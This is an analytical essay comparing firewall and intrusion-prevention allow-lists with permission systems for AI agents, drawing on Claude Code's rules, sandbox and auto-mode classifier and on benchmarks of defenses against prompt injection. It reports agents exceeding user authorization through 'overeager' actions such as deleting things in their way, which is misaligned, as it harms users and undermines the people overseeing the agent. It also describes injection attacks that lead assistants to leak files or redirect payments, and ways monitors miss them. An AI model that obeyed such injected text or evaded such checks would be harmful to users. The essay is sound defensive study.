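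A full parser would help, but it wouldn't fully solve the problem. Even a clear command such as `python report.py` doesn't show what the script will do. In this respect, the problem is worse for agents than for networks, because a command can start a program whose behavior depends on other files and on data it receives later, while a packet stream can be interpreted in only a limited number of ways.

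Claude Code also rejects some overly broad rules. It ignores an allow rule that uses a wildcard to cover every tool, although it accepts the same pattern in a deny rule. But users can still allow all shell commands by listing `Bash`, and a rule that has a wildcard for the `git` subcommand followed by other words produces only a warning. Among programs that launch other programs, a wildcard after `devbox run` permits whatever command follows, but a wildcard after `watch` doesn't remove the prompt.

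Anthropic refers users to the sandbox for limits that don't depend on a command's text, because the operating system enforces them. Handley and colleagues considered the similar remedy of running a network's intrusion detection system on every destination machine. They set it aside because it gives up the advantage of protecting a whole site with a few monitors. That objection is weaker for a coding agent, because its commands often run on the same machine as the harness.

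The sandbox is off by default, according to Anthropic, and unless the user changes a setting, it fails open if it can't start. Users can also list commands to run outside it, and Claude Code again identifies these by matching the text of each call. When a match is in doubt, the result is usually safe, because a call stays in the sandbox unless every command in it matches. Allow rules are riskier because a rule that approves a command also approves retrying it outside the sandbox. A broad rule can therefore remove the protection that was supposed to compensate for its breadth.

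### Paths, web addresses and typed calls

File paths have the same problem as commands, because one file can have several names. In an example from UT Austin, an agent may read only files under `/repo`. It requests `/repo/exports/latest`, which looks acceptable, but that name is a link to `/private/payroll`. The checker can avoid this mistake by having the operating system resolve the path, then checking the result.

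Claude Code does this, and its file tools check again when they open the file, in case the link has changed. If Claude Code can't determine where a path leads, the tools refuse the operation. Anthropic documents that before version 2.1.268, a deny rule written for a linked folder didn't apply when the agent requested the same files by their real location. A network monitor would make a similar error if it didn't recognize that two forms of a request were equivalent.

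Rules that match web addresses inside shell commands are equally unreliable. Anthropic calls patterns that try to restrict a command's arguments "fragile", and gives the example of a rule meant to limit the download program `curl` to GitHub. The rule fails to match if an option comes before the address or if the address is stored in a variable. When an allow rule fails this way, the user gets an unnecessary prompt, but a deny rule would let the request through.

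Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages is easier to restrict because its rules check only the hostname. Those rules don't limit shell commands, which can still reach any address, so Anthropic recommends adding the sandbox's network list when the restriction must hold.

A proxy can check the request that a command produces instead of the command itself. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes one for Git. The agent's Git program connects to the proxy with a limited credential. The proxy checks the exchange, including whether a push goes to the permitted branch, and only then adds the real credential and forwards the request to GitHub. A push still has to pass this check if its command is written in an unusual form. As with network proxies, however, each service needs a separate proxy built to interpret it.

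The failure is much less serious for typed tool calls, whose arguments are separate fields with fixed meanings. If a refund tool takes a customer number and an amount, the harness can check that the amount is below $100 and pass that same amount to the payment service, with no shell in between to change it. A schema "validates a string, not where the string resolves" (UT Austin), so typing helps less when a field contains a path, a web address or code that another program still has to interpret.

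Even a simple field may accept two names for the same thing. Claude Code lets users deny calls by the value of a field, such as the model a subagent should use. According to Anthropic, a rule that names the model `opus` matches that short name but not the model's full identifier, and no rule on a field's value matches if the agent omits the field. A developer can avoid both problems by requiring the field and accepting only one form of each value, which is far easier for a model name or a customer number than for a shell command.

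## Can harm be done using only what is permitted?

A harness can parse a refund call correctly, confirm that the tool is on the permission list and the amount is below the limit, and still pay the wrong customer. Network lists and agent lists can both fail this way, because permitting an action usually permits its harmful uses too.

### Attacks that follow the protocol

Stateful protocol analysis can't detect an attack that follows the protocol. Scarfone and Mell describe a similar gap in signature-based detection, which misses an attack made up of several events if none of them clearly indicates an attack on its own.

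Attackers can steal data through services that an organization permits. In 2015 the security company FireEye described HAMMERTOSS, malware that received its instructions through Twitter and GitHub and uploaded stolen data to cloud storage. Many organizations let their staff use all of these services. A firewall that checks only the name of the server can't distinguish the attacker's storage account from the company's own. Removing the storage service from the allow-list would stop the uploads, but it would also stop any work that depends on the service.

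Valid commands can also damage machinery. In the 2007 Aurora test, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory damaged a diesel generator by rapidly opening and closing the circuit breakers that connected it to the electricity grid. The generator kept reconnecting while it was out of step with the grid. The harm came from the timing of the commands, which a usable list has to permit because operators need to open and close breakers. Aurora was a demonstration, so it shows that such damage is possible but not that it is common.

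Narrower rules would help in both cases. A company could permit uploads only to its own storage account, and a power plant could keep a breaker from closing until the generator and the grid are synchronized. But these rules need information that a server name or a command doesn't contain.

The problem matters more for agents, because the tools an attacker wants are often the ones the user's task needs. Sequences of actions make it worse. An agent that chooses among 12 permitted actions at each of six steps can follow 12⁶ = 2,985,984 different sequences, even if the arguments never vary. A list of single actions permits all of them. To prevent the agent from reading a confidential file and then emailing a stranger, the list must forbid one of those actions altogether. An IPS vendor can model the sequences in a protocol such as FTP because a published standard describes them, but no standard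 describes the steps of an office task.

### One office assistant under three rules

Suppose an AI office assistant is allowed to read mail, read files and send mail. The user asks it to check the morning's messages and send the meeting agenda to Priya, a colleague. One of the messages contains an instruction for the assistant to forward the company's salary file to an outside address.

A developer could restrict the assistant with a list of tool names, here those of the three tools, and could add a list of permitted recipients, here the company's staff. The developer could instead use a provenance rule, which permits an action only if its arguments came from a trusted source. In this example, the user's request must name both the recipient and the file.

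The table adds three other emails that the assistant might try to send on other occasions.

| Email | Tool names | Permitted recipients | Provenance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agenda to Priya, as the user asked | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| The salary file to an outside address, as a message asked | Permitted | Blocked | Blocked |
| The salary file to a colleague, as a message asked | Permitted | Permitted | Blocked |
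| A price list to a new customer, whose address the user typed | Permitted | Blocked | Permitted |
| "Whatever file Priya asks for in her message" | Permitted | Permitted | Blocked |

The list of tool names blocks only calls to unlisted tools, so it permits both emails that leak the salary file, as well as every email the user wants.

The recipient list stops only the leak to the outside address. An attacker who has taken over a colleague's account could still receive the file. The list also blocks the email to the new customer until somebody adds that customer's address.

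The provenance rule blocks both leaks without a list of people or files, but it also blocks the file Priya asked for, because the filename came from her message. The developer could make an exception when the user names a particular message as the source of a filename. The assistant could then send Priya the right file, but an attacker who controlled her account could ask for the salary file.

None of these rules checks the text of the email. An injected instruction could make the assistant give Priya the wrong meeting time while sending the right file to the right person.

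### The confused deputy

In the leaks, the attacker supplies only a filename and an address, and the assistant has the authority to read the file and send the email. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the same arrangement in a much older program.

The program was a compiler, which translates source code into a form that a computer can run. It belonged to Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging information. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

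Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources and no way to state which one it was using. It was supposed to write the statistics with its own authority and the debugging information with the user's. The operating system checked only whether the compiler was allowed to write to the file.

Tymshare's programmers could have made the compiler reject the name of the billing file, but the directory contained other sensitive files, and some users might have had a legitimate reason to write there. They added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Meanwhile, the rule for opening a file had grown to include 14 "ands" and "ors".

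Hardy's solution was the capability, an object that both identifies a resource and authorizes its use. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give the compiler another for the debugging file. A user who knew the billing file's name but had no capability for it couldn't make the compiler write to it.

An agent has a worse version of the compiler's problem. The compiler's code handled the user's filename separately from its own, but a language model receives the user's request and a stranger's message in the same context. Software outside the model therefore has to track who supplied what.

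Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of common toolkits for building agents, including LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. Each lets a developer choose which tools the model may call, but none checks by default whether the values in a particular call are authorized before the tool runs, which leaves that check to the developer. Stripe's service may do further checks that aren't visible in the public code.

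Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap with LangChain and a simulated merchant account. A prepared tool call changed the account that receives the merchant's money to an attacker's. The call had the right format, so LangChain carried it out. Mellafe Zuvic's checker, ScopeGate, blocked the same call because the new account wasn't on the operator's list of verified accounts.

ScopeGate also limits payment amounts and denies calls to unlisted tools. A bug in an early version let the special value "not a number" past the spending limit, because a simple check of whether that value exceeds the limit returns false. In a later test, an attacking model received the reason for each refusal and could adapt over 40 attempts. It made 29 unauthorized calls, and ScopeGate refused them all.

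Mellafe Zuvic says the list of accounts must never come from a model's output, because an injected instruction could then add the attacker's account. This rule is practical for a merchant with one account, but an office assistant may need a new recipient every day, and often only the user's request identifies the right one.

### Choosing tools for each task

An early approach was to tailor the list of permitted tools to each request. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced a benchmark of 97 user tasks involving office software, Slack, banking and travel, which it combined with attackers' goals to make 629 security tests. It used these tests to compare several defenses against injected instructions.

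One defense, a tool filter, has the model choose the tools that the user's task requires before it reads any outside material, then limits it to those tools. With the filter, the study's strongest attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 7.5% of cases. Without a defense, a single wording of the attack succeeded in up to 47.7% of cases.

The filter worked well because many tasks only required reading, while the attacks required writing. If the user wants a summary of some emails, the model selects the tool for reading mail, and an injected instruction to send something fails. But in 17% of cases, the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack. The office assistant, for example, needs the same tools to send the agenda as to leak the salary file.

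*AgentDojo* identifies other gaps. The agent may not know which tools it needs until it sees the result of an earlier call. If the agent keeps its context from one task to the next, an injected instruction can tell it to wait for a task that provides the tools the attack needs. Some attacks need no extra action. A hotel's listing could instruct the agent to recommend that hotel, and the agent would give the user a bad answer without misusing any tool.

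Later work separates the attacks that a tool filter can stop from those it can't. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) divided AgentDojo's tests into 524 in which the attack needed a different tool and 85 in which it misused a tool that the task needed. The filter remained noticeably more vulnerable to the second kind. To stop these attacks, a defense has to examine the arguments passed to the tool.

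### Tying arguments to a source

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor called FORGE that tracks where information came from. It records messages, tool calls and results as events, and links each event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. Before an action runs, FORGE checks it against written rules about these events.

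Their main example is an assistant that reads a document from an outside vendor, reads a sensitive internal file and then tries to email someone outside the company. The user may have good reasons to want any of these actions, so the rule concerns the combination:

- An event is *tainted* if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event.
- An event *has a secret* if it is sensitive input or depends on an event that has a secret.
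- FORGE denies an action if it sends something outside, is tainted and has a secret.

The first two definitions refer to themselves, so they apply however many steps separate the document from the email. FORGE can still permit an outside email that depends only on public information.

Palumbo and colleagues ran this example five times with GPT-4.1-mini. When the agent had only a prompt telling it not to leak data, it sent top-secret plans to the attacker every time. With the rule in FORGE, it never sent them, but it still sent a harmless internal report every time.

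The same method can require steps to happen in the right order. In a version for a coding agent, FORGE blocks code uploads until security scans have covered every recent edit. A list of commands could permit or forbid the upload, but couldn't make it depend on the scans.

A rule about influence can easily block too much. Any text in a model's context might have affected its next output, so FORGE links each new message from the model to the whole conversation the model received. If the assistant has read one untrusted email, everything it does later counts as tainted. A policy that forbids any consequential action after untrusted input would stop the assistant from sending the agenda to Priya, even though the user asked it to.

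*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. A provenance rule applies this distinction to an agent's arguments. It permits the email to Priya because the user's request justifies it, whatever else the agent has read.

Palumbo and colleagues compared a policy of each kind on AgentDojo. The stricter one is an information-flow policy adapted from an earlier system, FIDES. It prohibits consequential actions whenever the context contains untrusted material. Their own provenance policy checks whether the user requested the effect and whether its target came from an acceptable source. The agent used GPT-4o, and every configuration in the table repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. The figures are averages over five rounds, each with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks.

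| Added defense | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| Information-flow policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.3% |
| Provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.2% |

The last column doesn't count an attack as successful if FORGE blocked all of its harmful calls. The provenance policy stopped about as many attacks as the information-flow policy and let the agent complete nearly twice as many tasks. The few attacks that still worked affected the agent's written answer, which FORGE didn't check.

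### Writing the rules for one request

FORGE needs a policy before the task begins. The ToolFence system of Li and colleagues writes a new one for each request. A separate language model receives the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools, but none of the emails, web pages or files that the agent will read. It lists the calls that the task requires and assigns each argument one of these sources:

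- The value must match one in the user's request or in a trusted record.
- The value must appear in a particular part of the output from a particular tool.
- The agent may choose the value, because it isn't sensitive.

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill. Ordinary software checks that the amount matches the request and that the recipient matches the bill. If another message contains a different account number, the software refuses a payment to that account. It also allows only one payment, so the agent can't repeat a correct one.

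ToolFence would also permit the file that Priya asked for, if the policy took the filename from Priya's message. But matching a value to its source doesn't show that the source is honest. If a criminal sends a false bill and the user asks the agent to pay it, the criminal's account number passes the check.

When a legitimate task needs a call that the policy left out, ToolFence uses another isolated model to decide whether to add it. That makes the system more flexible, but granting new authority then depends on a model's judgment.

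*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses policies that developers write in advance for each application. The system treats the user's request and selected fields from the application as trusted, and free text such as the body of an email as untrusted. The policy marks sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, and AgentCap refuses a call if a marked argument is supported only by untrusted text. A value that appears in both trusted and untrusted sources is acceptable, so an attacker can't block a legitimate payment by mentioning its recipient.

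AgentCap gives the agent a signed token for each approved call. In its sample banking policy, the token for sending money allows one payment within 30 seconds, and the agent must first have permission to check the balance. AgentCap calls these tokens capabilities, after Hardy's idea. In Hardy's system, though, a capability identified the exact file. A payment tool still receives the recipient as text that the model wrote, so AgentCap needs the separate check on where that text came from.

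On AgentDojo, AgentCap reduced the success rate of attacks against GPT-4o from 45.6% to 5.1%, and against GPT-5.4 from 33.2% to zero. The attacks that still worked against GPT-4o either changed only the agent's written answer or exploited gaps in the policy, where the relevant argument had not been marked as sensitive or the attacker's value came through a field that had not been labeled untrusted.

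### How much protection the argument checks add

Li and colleagues removed the argument checks to measure how much they contributed. They used Llama 3.3 70B and a mixture of attacks through tool results and through text planted in the agent's memory. The attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time against the complete system and 24.0% of the time without the checks on sensitive arguments. Under attack, the agent completed 44.3% of its tasks with the checks and 45.0% without them, so the checks barely reduced its useful work in this test.

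Another test shows why a correct argument may not be enough. Li and colleagues collected 285 unauthorized calls and 227 legitimate ones, and added the checks one at a time:

| Check added | Further unauthorized calls refused |
|---|---|
| Tool name | 31 |
| Source of each argument | 23 |
| Stage of the task | 113 |
| Number of uses | 113 |

The last two checks refused calls that had acceptable arguments but came at the wrong point in the task or repeated an action. The results show that the checks cover different failures, but not how common each problem is, because Li and colleagues deliberately added calls of both kinds to the collection. All 227 legitimate calls still passed.

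Five unauthorized calls also passed, all from a single task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. Every check on the number's source succeeded because the user had supplied it, so a provenance rule can't protect a user who has already been deceived.

ToolFence did much worse against attacks that develop over many steps. It reduced their success rate from 76.3% to 29.4% when the agent used Qwen3-max, and from 82.1% to 38.3% when it used Llama 3.3 70B. The attacker spreads the instructions over several records so that the harmful action looks necessary to the task, and the model that reviews missing permissions can then approve it. None of the 11 other defenses in the comparison held these attacks to a lower success rate.

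A benchmark with a fixed set of attacks can also make a defense look stronger than it is. *AgentDojo* warns that it is easy to build a defense that stops particular attacks but fails when the attacker adapts. Li and colleagues used six existing styles of injected instruction in their AgentDojo tests, and Palumbo and colleagues used one. Rewording the instruction wouldn't affect a fixed check on a payment's recipient, but an attacker who knew the policy could look for tool-call arguments that it doesn't restrict.

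### Are such policies too restrictive or too hard to write?

A developer might accept these security results and still reject the policies, because a rule that stops an attack can also stop ordinary work. The next table compares the same agent's results on AgentDojo with and without each system. Changes in task completion are in percentage points.

| System and agent's model | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
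|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0% | −2.0 | +6.9 |
| ToolFence, Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% → 0% | −2.3 | +7.5 |
| AgentCap, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | −3.1 | +1.3 |
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | −7.2 | −0.6 |
| FORGE provenance policy, GPT-4o | 14.1% → 0.2% | −21.2 | −8.7 |

Provenance rules reduced the ordinary work agents completed by 2 to 21 points. Under attack, some agents completed more tasks with the rules than without them, probably because an unprotected agent can abandon the user's task to follow an injected instruction.

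The rows aren't a fair ranking of the systems. Palumbo and colleagues ran 949 attacks on agents using GPT-4o, as did Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, but without any defense the attacks succeeded 25.2% of the time in one study and 45.6% in the other. AgentCap's figures also come from a single run for each model. Its developers wrote the policies before the tests and didn't change them afterward, but they had read the descriptions of the user tasks. A company can't read its employees' requests in advance, so its policies would probably fit less well.

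AgentCap cost more on InjecAgent, another benchmark of injected instructions, where ordinary task completion fell by 11.7 points with GPT-4o and 5.9 with GPT-5.4.

Rules that a model writes for each task can also be too narrow. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared AgentCap with Progent, in which the model that runs the agent also writes the policies. With GPT-4o, the agent completed 68.0% of ordinary tasks under Progent and 78.4% under AgentCap. Progent's policies often permitted only the argument values that the model had anticipated, so they refused legitimate calls with other values.

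ToolFence avoids much of that loss by adding permissions during the task. When Li and colleagues turned this feature off in their test with Llama, successful attacks fell only from 5.1% to 4.8%, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%. Most of the lost work in that test came from being unable to add permissions, and very little came from checking the arguments.

Strict rules can improve an agent's work when its mistakes are violations of a written policy. Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to enforce a simulated airline's and a simulated shop's rules on matters such as cancellations and refunds. Averaged over three models, task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop, although Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse on the airline tasks. FORGE returned an explanation with each refusal, so the agent could correct its mistake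 and try again.

Those rules began as hundreds of lines of ordinary English. A language model can translate such text into FORGE's rule language, but it may omit a condition or invent one, and FORGE enforces mistaken rules as reliably as correct ones. Palumbo and colleagues therefore recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the text.

Software can find some of the mistakes. AgentCap's policy checker found that, under a customer-service policy with eight permissions, the agent could never delete a customer's record because one rule required a permission that another excluded. This kind of check finds contradictions, but it can't detect that a developer forgot to mark an argument as sensitive.

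A simpler defense, such as the tool filter, may be enough for some agents. In the GPT-4o comparison, the agent completed about 11 percentage points more of its ordinary tasks with the tool filter than with the provenance policy, but the filter let through about 29 of every 949 attacks, compared with about two. That rate might be acceptable for an assistant that can only book meeting rooms, but probably not for one that can pay bills.

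## What does it cost to keep a list strict and correct?

A list becomes less suitable for its network or task as machines, staff and software change. Administrators have to keep adding missing entries and removing obsolete ones, and studies of real firewalls suggest that they are much better at adding. With AI agents, users do much of this work, often by answering a prompt while busy with something else.

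### Errors in real firewall rules

Companies rarely let outsiders read their firewall rules, because the rules would help an attacker find a way in. Avishai Wool had access to some because he developed a commercial program that audits them. In *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (2004), Wool examined 37 rule sets from 2000 and 2001, all for Check Point firewalls. The average set had 144 rules and the largest had 2,671.

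Not knowing what each company meant to permit, Wool checked the firewalls for 12 settings that break widely accepted guidelines. Nine of these each appeared in more than half of the firewalls. Almost 80% had a rule that let in any service from outside, and almost 80% accepted management connections over insecure protocols. A rule that admits any service undoes most of the benefit of default-deny, because it leaves the default almost nothing to block for the machines it covers.

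Wool (2010), in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, repeated the work on 84 rule sets from 2003 to 2005, 54 for Check Point firewalls and 30 for Cisco's. This time Wool looked for 36 errors that could occur with either maker. These were among the results:

| Error | Share of firewalls |
|---|---|
| More than 256 internal addresses may send mail directly to the internet | Over 80% |
| Internal machines may use outside peer-to-peer services | Over 60% |
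| A rule permits any service to any destination | Over 60% |
| Incoming mail may reach more than 256 addresses | Over 45% |
| Microsoft's NetBIOS file- and printer-sharing services may come in from outside | 42% |

The threshold of 256 addresses makes it possible to judge a rule without knowing the network. Few organizations have hundreds of mail servers, so a rule that lets mail reach that many addresses probably also covers machines nobody meant to expose.

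Both studies found more errors in more complicated rule sets. For Check Point firewalls, the 2010 study measured complexity as

FC = (rules × interfaces) + objects

where an interface is a connection to one part of the network, and an object is a named address or group of addresses. The number of errors was roughly 8 × log₁₀(FC) − 10. A firewall with 100 rules, four interfaces and 600 objects has a complexity of 1,000, so the formula predicts 14 of the 36 errors. For a firewall ten times as complex, it predicts 22.

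Wool concludes that complex rule sets are too hard to manage, and recommends giving a new part of the network its own firewall instead of adding more rules to the main one. The formula only partly supports this advice. Two firewalls with a complexity of 500 would have about 24 errors between them, while one with a complexity of 1,000 would have about 14, but each of the 24 would expose a smaller part of the network. The correlation also doesn't prove that complexity confuses administrators, because a large rule set has more chances to contain at least one example of each type of error.

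Better defaults had a limited effect. In the first study, rule sets on newer versions of Check Point's software averaged 7.17 errors, compared with 9.63 on older versions, probably because the newer versions had safer initial settings. But administrators who upgraded an existing rule set kept its old, insecure settings. The second study counted only errors in rules that administrators had written themselves, and found no improvement in newer versions from either maker.

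Neither sample was random. The organizations had paid for an audit, so their firewalls may have been worse than average. The data is also more than twenty years old.

Deng, Pu and colleagues, in *Beyond the Horizon* (2025), avoided the need for volunteers by testing firewalls from the outside. They looked for rules that let packets in because of their source port. If a firewall judges each packet separately, without tracking connections, an administrator who wants staff to be able to visit websites needs one rule that lets packets out to port 80 and another that lets the replies back in from port 80. But senders choose their own source port, so an attacker who sends from port 80 satisfies the second rule and can open a connection to a machine that the firewall was supposed to protect.

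Deng and colleagues scanned the internet for 15 high-risk services, using two source ports that such rules often permit. They found more than two million services that they could reach only from those ports, including hundreds of unprotected databases and shared folders. The mistake is therefore common, but when they ran decoy machines for four months, they saw little sign that attackers were exploiting it. Firewalls that track connections can avoid the mistake because they recognize replies without a second rule.

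### Why old entries stay

In the study by Deng and colleagues, the faulty rule was usually wrong from the start. Other rules are correct at first and become wrong later. Will (2003) complained in *Firewall Rule Review* that administrators kept adding rules and removed none.

Recent figures come mostly from companies that sell software for managing rules. FireMon's *58% of Firewalls Fail High Severity Compliance Checks* (2026) reports that 69% of its customers' rules were unused, 45% had no owner or documentation, and 17% were redundant or *shadowed*, meaning other rules overlapped or overrode them. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a rule counts as unused if no traffic matched it during the measurement period.

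A year earlier, FireMon had found that 30% of rules were unused and 6% lacked an owner or documentation, according to Carrier Management (2025). Firewalls are unlikely to have deteriorated that much in a year. The earlier figures came from new customers, so the two samples probably differ, and neither is a reliable estimate for firewalls in general.

Infosecurity Magazine explains that unused rules stay because nobody can be certain which are safe to remove. As Saltzer and Schroeder's argument implies, if an administrator deletes a rule that a quarterly backup needs, someone complains, but an unnecessary rule may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it. Complaints therefore tend to make a list more permissive over time.

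Temporary exceptions become permanent in the same way. A company might let a contractor's IP address connect to a database for a week, then forget to remove the rule when the contractor leaves. If the internet provider later assigns that address to another customer, that customer gets the contractor's access. If the forgotten entry is in an exemption list, the IPS also won't inspect the new customer's traffic. A company may also keep an address on a deny-list long after the attacker has stopped using it. Scarfone and Mell recommend regularly checking every entry in both kinds of list.

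*Provably Secure Networks* (2017) includes two snapshots of a large real rule set, which grew from 2,800 rules in 2013 to about 4,000 in 2014. Analysis can sometimes prove that a rule is unnecessary. The paper also describes a rule on a working firewall that could never apply to any traffic. To check this, the operators changed the rule to only log matches, and saw none for months. Most unused rules are harder to judge, because traffic could still match them even if none has recently.

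Vigilance Security Magazine's *The Life and Times of a Firewall Policy Rule* recommends recording an owner and an expiry date for each rule. When the date approaches, someone asks the owner whether the rule is still needed. If everyone forgets about the rule, the access ends, and anyone who still needs it will notice. Guidance from the Missouri Office of Administration calls for reviews at least twice a year and after any significant security incident. It also calls for reviewers to try operations that the firewall should block, since reading the rules may not reveal that one of them doesn't work.

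### Trial runs that block nothing

A strict new list will probably omit something legitimate, and an administrator would prefer to discover this before enforcing the list. Scarfone and Mell describe a simulation mode on some intrusion prevention sensors that blocks nothing and records what the sensor would have blocked. They also recommend starting with only a few sensors, because a new system can produce more false alarms than its staff can sort through.

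In early 2026, Suricata's firewall mode had no option to test rules on live traffic without enforcing them. In *firewall*, a request in the project's issue tracker, Datre calls this a barrier to deploying a policy safely. Datre wants to load a set of rules, watch the logs for hours or days, confirm that the rules wouldn't block legitimate traffic, and then enforce them. In the proposed monitor mode, Suricata would evaluate each rule as usual but let every packet through and log any drop it would have made.

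Administrators can't easily get the same result from existing settings, according to Datre:

- They can't replace `drop` with `alert` in the firewall rules, because `alert` isn't a valid action on its own there.
- Running Suricata as a detection system doesn't help, because it then skips the firewall rules and their default policy.
- Changing the default policy to accept lets unlisted traffic through, but explicit drop rules still block packets.

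The request had low priority and nobody working on it about two months after Datre filed it.

A trial run, like an anomaly detector's training period, can miss rare legitimate traffic and include an attack already under way. The trial also leaves the network less protected while it runs, unless another device is enforcing a policy.

### How one approval becomes a standing rule

When Claude Code asks about an unlisted command, the user can approve it once or choose "don't ask again", which creates an allow rule. Later commands that match the rule run without a prompt.

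Suppose a developer reads a project's test script, approves `npm test` and chooses not to be asked again. The rule matches the command, but the script that the command runs can change. If the agent edits the script, or the developer downloads a new version of the project, `npm test` may do something the developer has never reviewed. Although the rule's text hasn't changed, the rule is then out of date, much like the contractor's week of access to the database.

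Users also write rules that are too broad from the start. In its August 2026 article on auto mode, Anthropic reported that 49.5% of active command-line users had manually added an allow rule for shell commands as of June. It said 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters, such as `Bash(python:*)`, which lets the agent run any Python program. The article doesn't make entirely clear whether those two figures are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. Either way, such rules were common, and they resemble the "any service" rules in Wool's firewalls.

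Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command or used `bypassPermissions` mode. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. Many users have therefore removed at least some of the prompts that a strict list would produce.

### How often people stop a dangerous command

The prompts that remain may not get much attention. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of them. Most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve those too, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they read plans more closely. But they may reject a plan because they dislike it, not because it is dangerous.

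A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

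The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a classifier decides instead of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, so it is possible to work out the rest:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

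Requiring approval from both a tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. Adding a typical user's approval would have provided almost no extra protection on these commands.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. A strict allow-list that triggers a prompt for every unlisted command can therefore make people worse at the review it depends on. Allowing more harmless commands might make people more attentive to the rest, though the study didn't test that.

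The study's testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose own files are at risk. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier for the classifier to judge than ambiguous requests would be. Anthropic didn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions.

Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions, using real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions, the agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who choose auto mode may do different work.

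### How Claude Code's classifier decides

Anthropic launched auto mode on March 24, 2026, according to Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). A downloaded project can't turn it on through its own settings (*Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, 2026).

In the original design described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, most actions never reach the classifier. Tools that only read, and commands that match a narrow allow rule, run without review. So do edits to files inside the project, because the user can inspect and reverse them with version control. The classifier reviews everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

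Auto mode ignores allow rules that Anthropic has listed as broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as the interpreter rules, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier. Anthropic says that any such list will be incomplete. The user's settings don't change, so the broad rules take effect again when the user switches to another mode.

The review has two stages. In the first, a language model gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks the action, the model examines the same information again and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions:

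| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents: harmless ones blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real "overeager" actions: dangerous ones allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data: dangerous ones allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An agent takes an overeager action when it tries to help but exceeds what the user authorized, for example by deleting something that was in its way. The second stage removed most of the false positives but let more of these actions through. Harmless actions are far more common than dangerous ones, so even a false-positive rate of 0.4% could account for many of the blocks, for the reason Axelsson gave. But a mistaken block usually requires only another attempt. Claude receives an explanation and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user, or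 stops if the run is automated and no user is present.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Leaving out the explanations prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve something. Leaving out the results keeps injected instructions in a web page or file away from the classifier. If an instruction in a file leads the agent to try to send the user's passwords to a website, the classifier can still detect that the user never asked for this.

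Under this design, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or guessed it. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but gave too much weight to something the user had said. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

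The classifier also needs some upkeep. Its instructions contain more than 20 kinds of action to block, a list of exceptions, and a description of the websites, storage accounts and services the user trusts. At launch, the default description listed only the current code repository as trusted. An organization that wants fewer mistaken blocks has to describe its systems and update that description when they change.

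Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, including whether a code repository is public and whether a command might discard unsaved work. Apollo Research tested the classifier with artificial attacks before and after some of these changes. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and the classifier also improved on attacks Anthropic had not seen.

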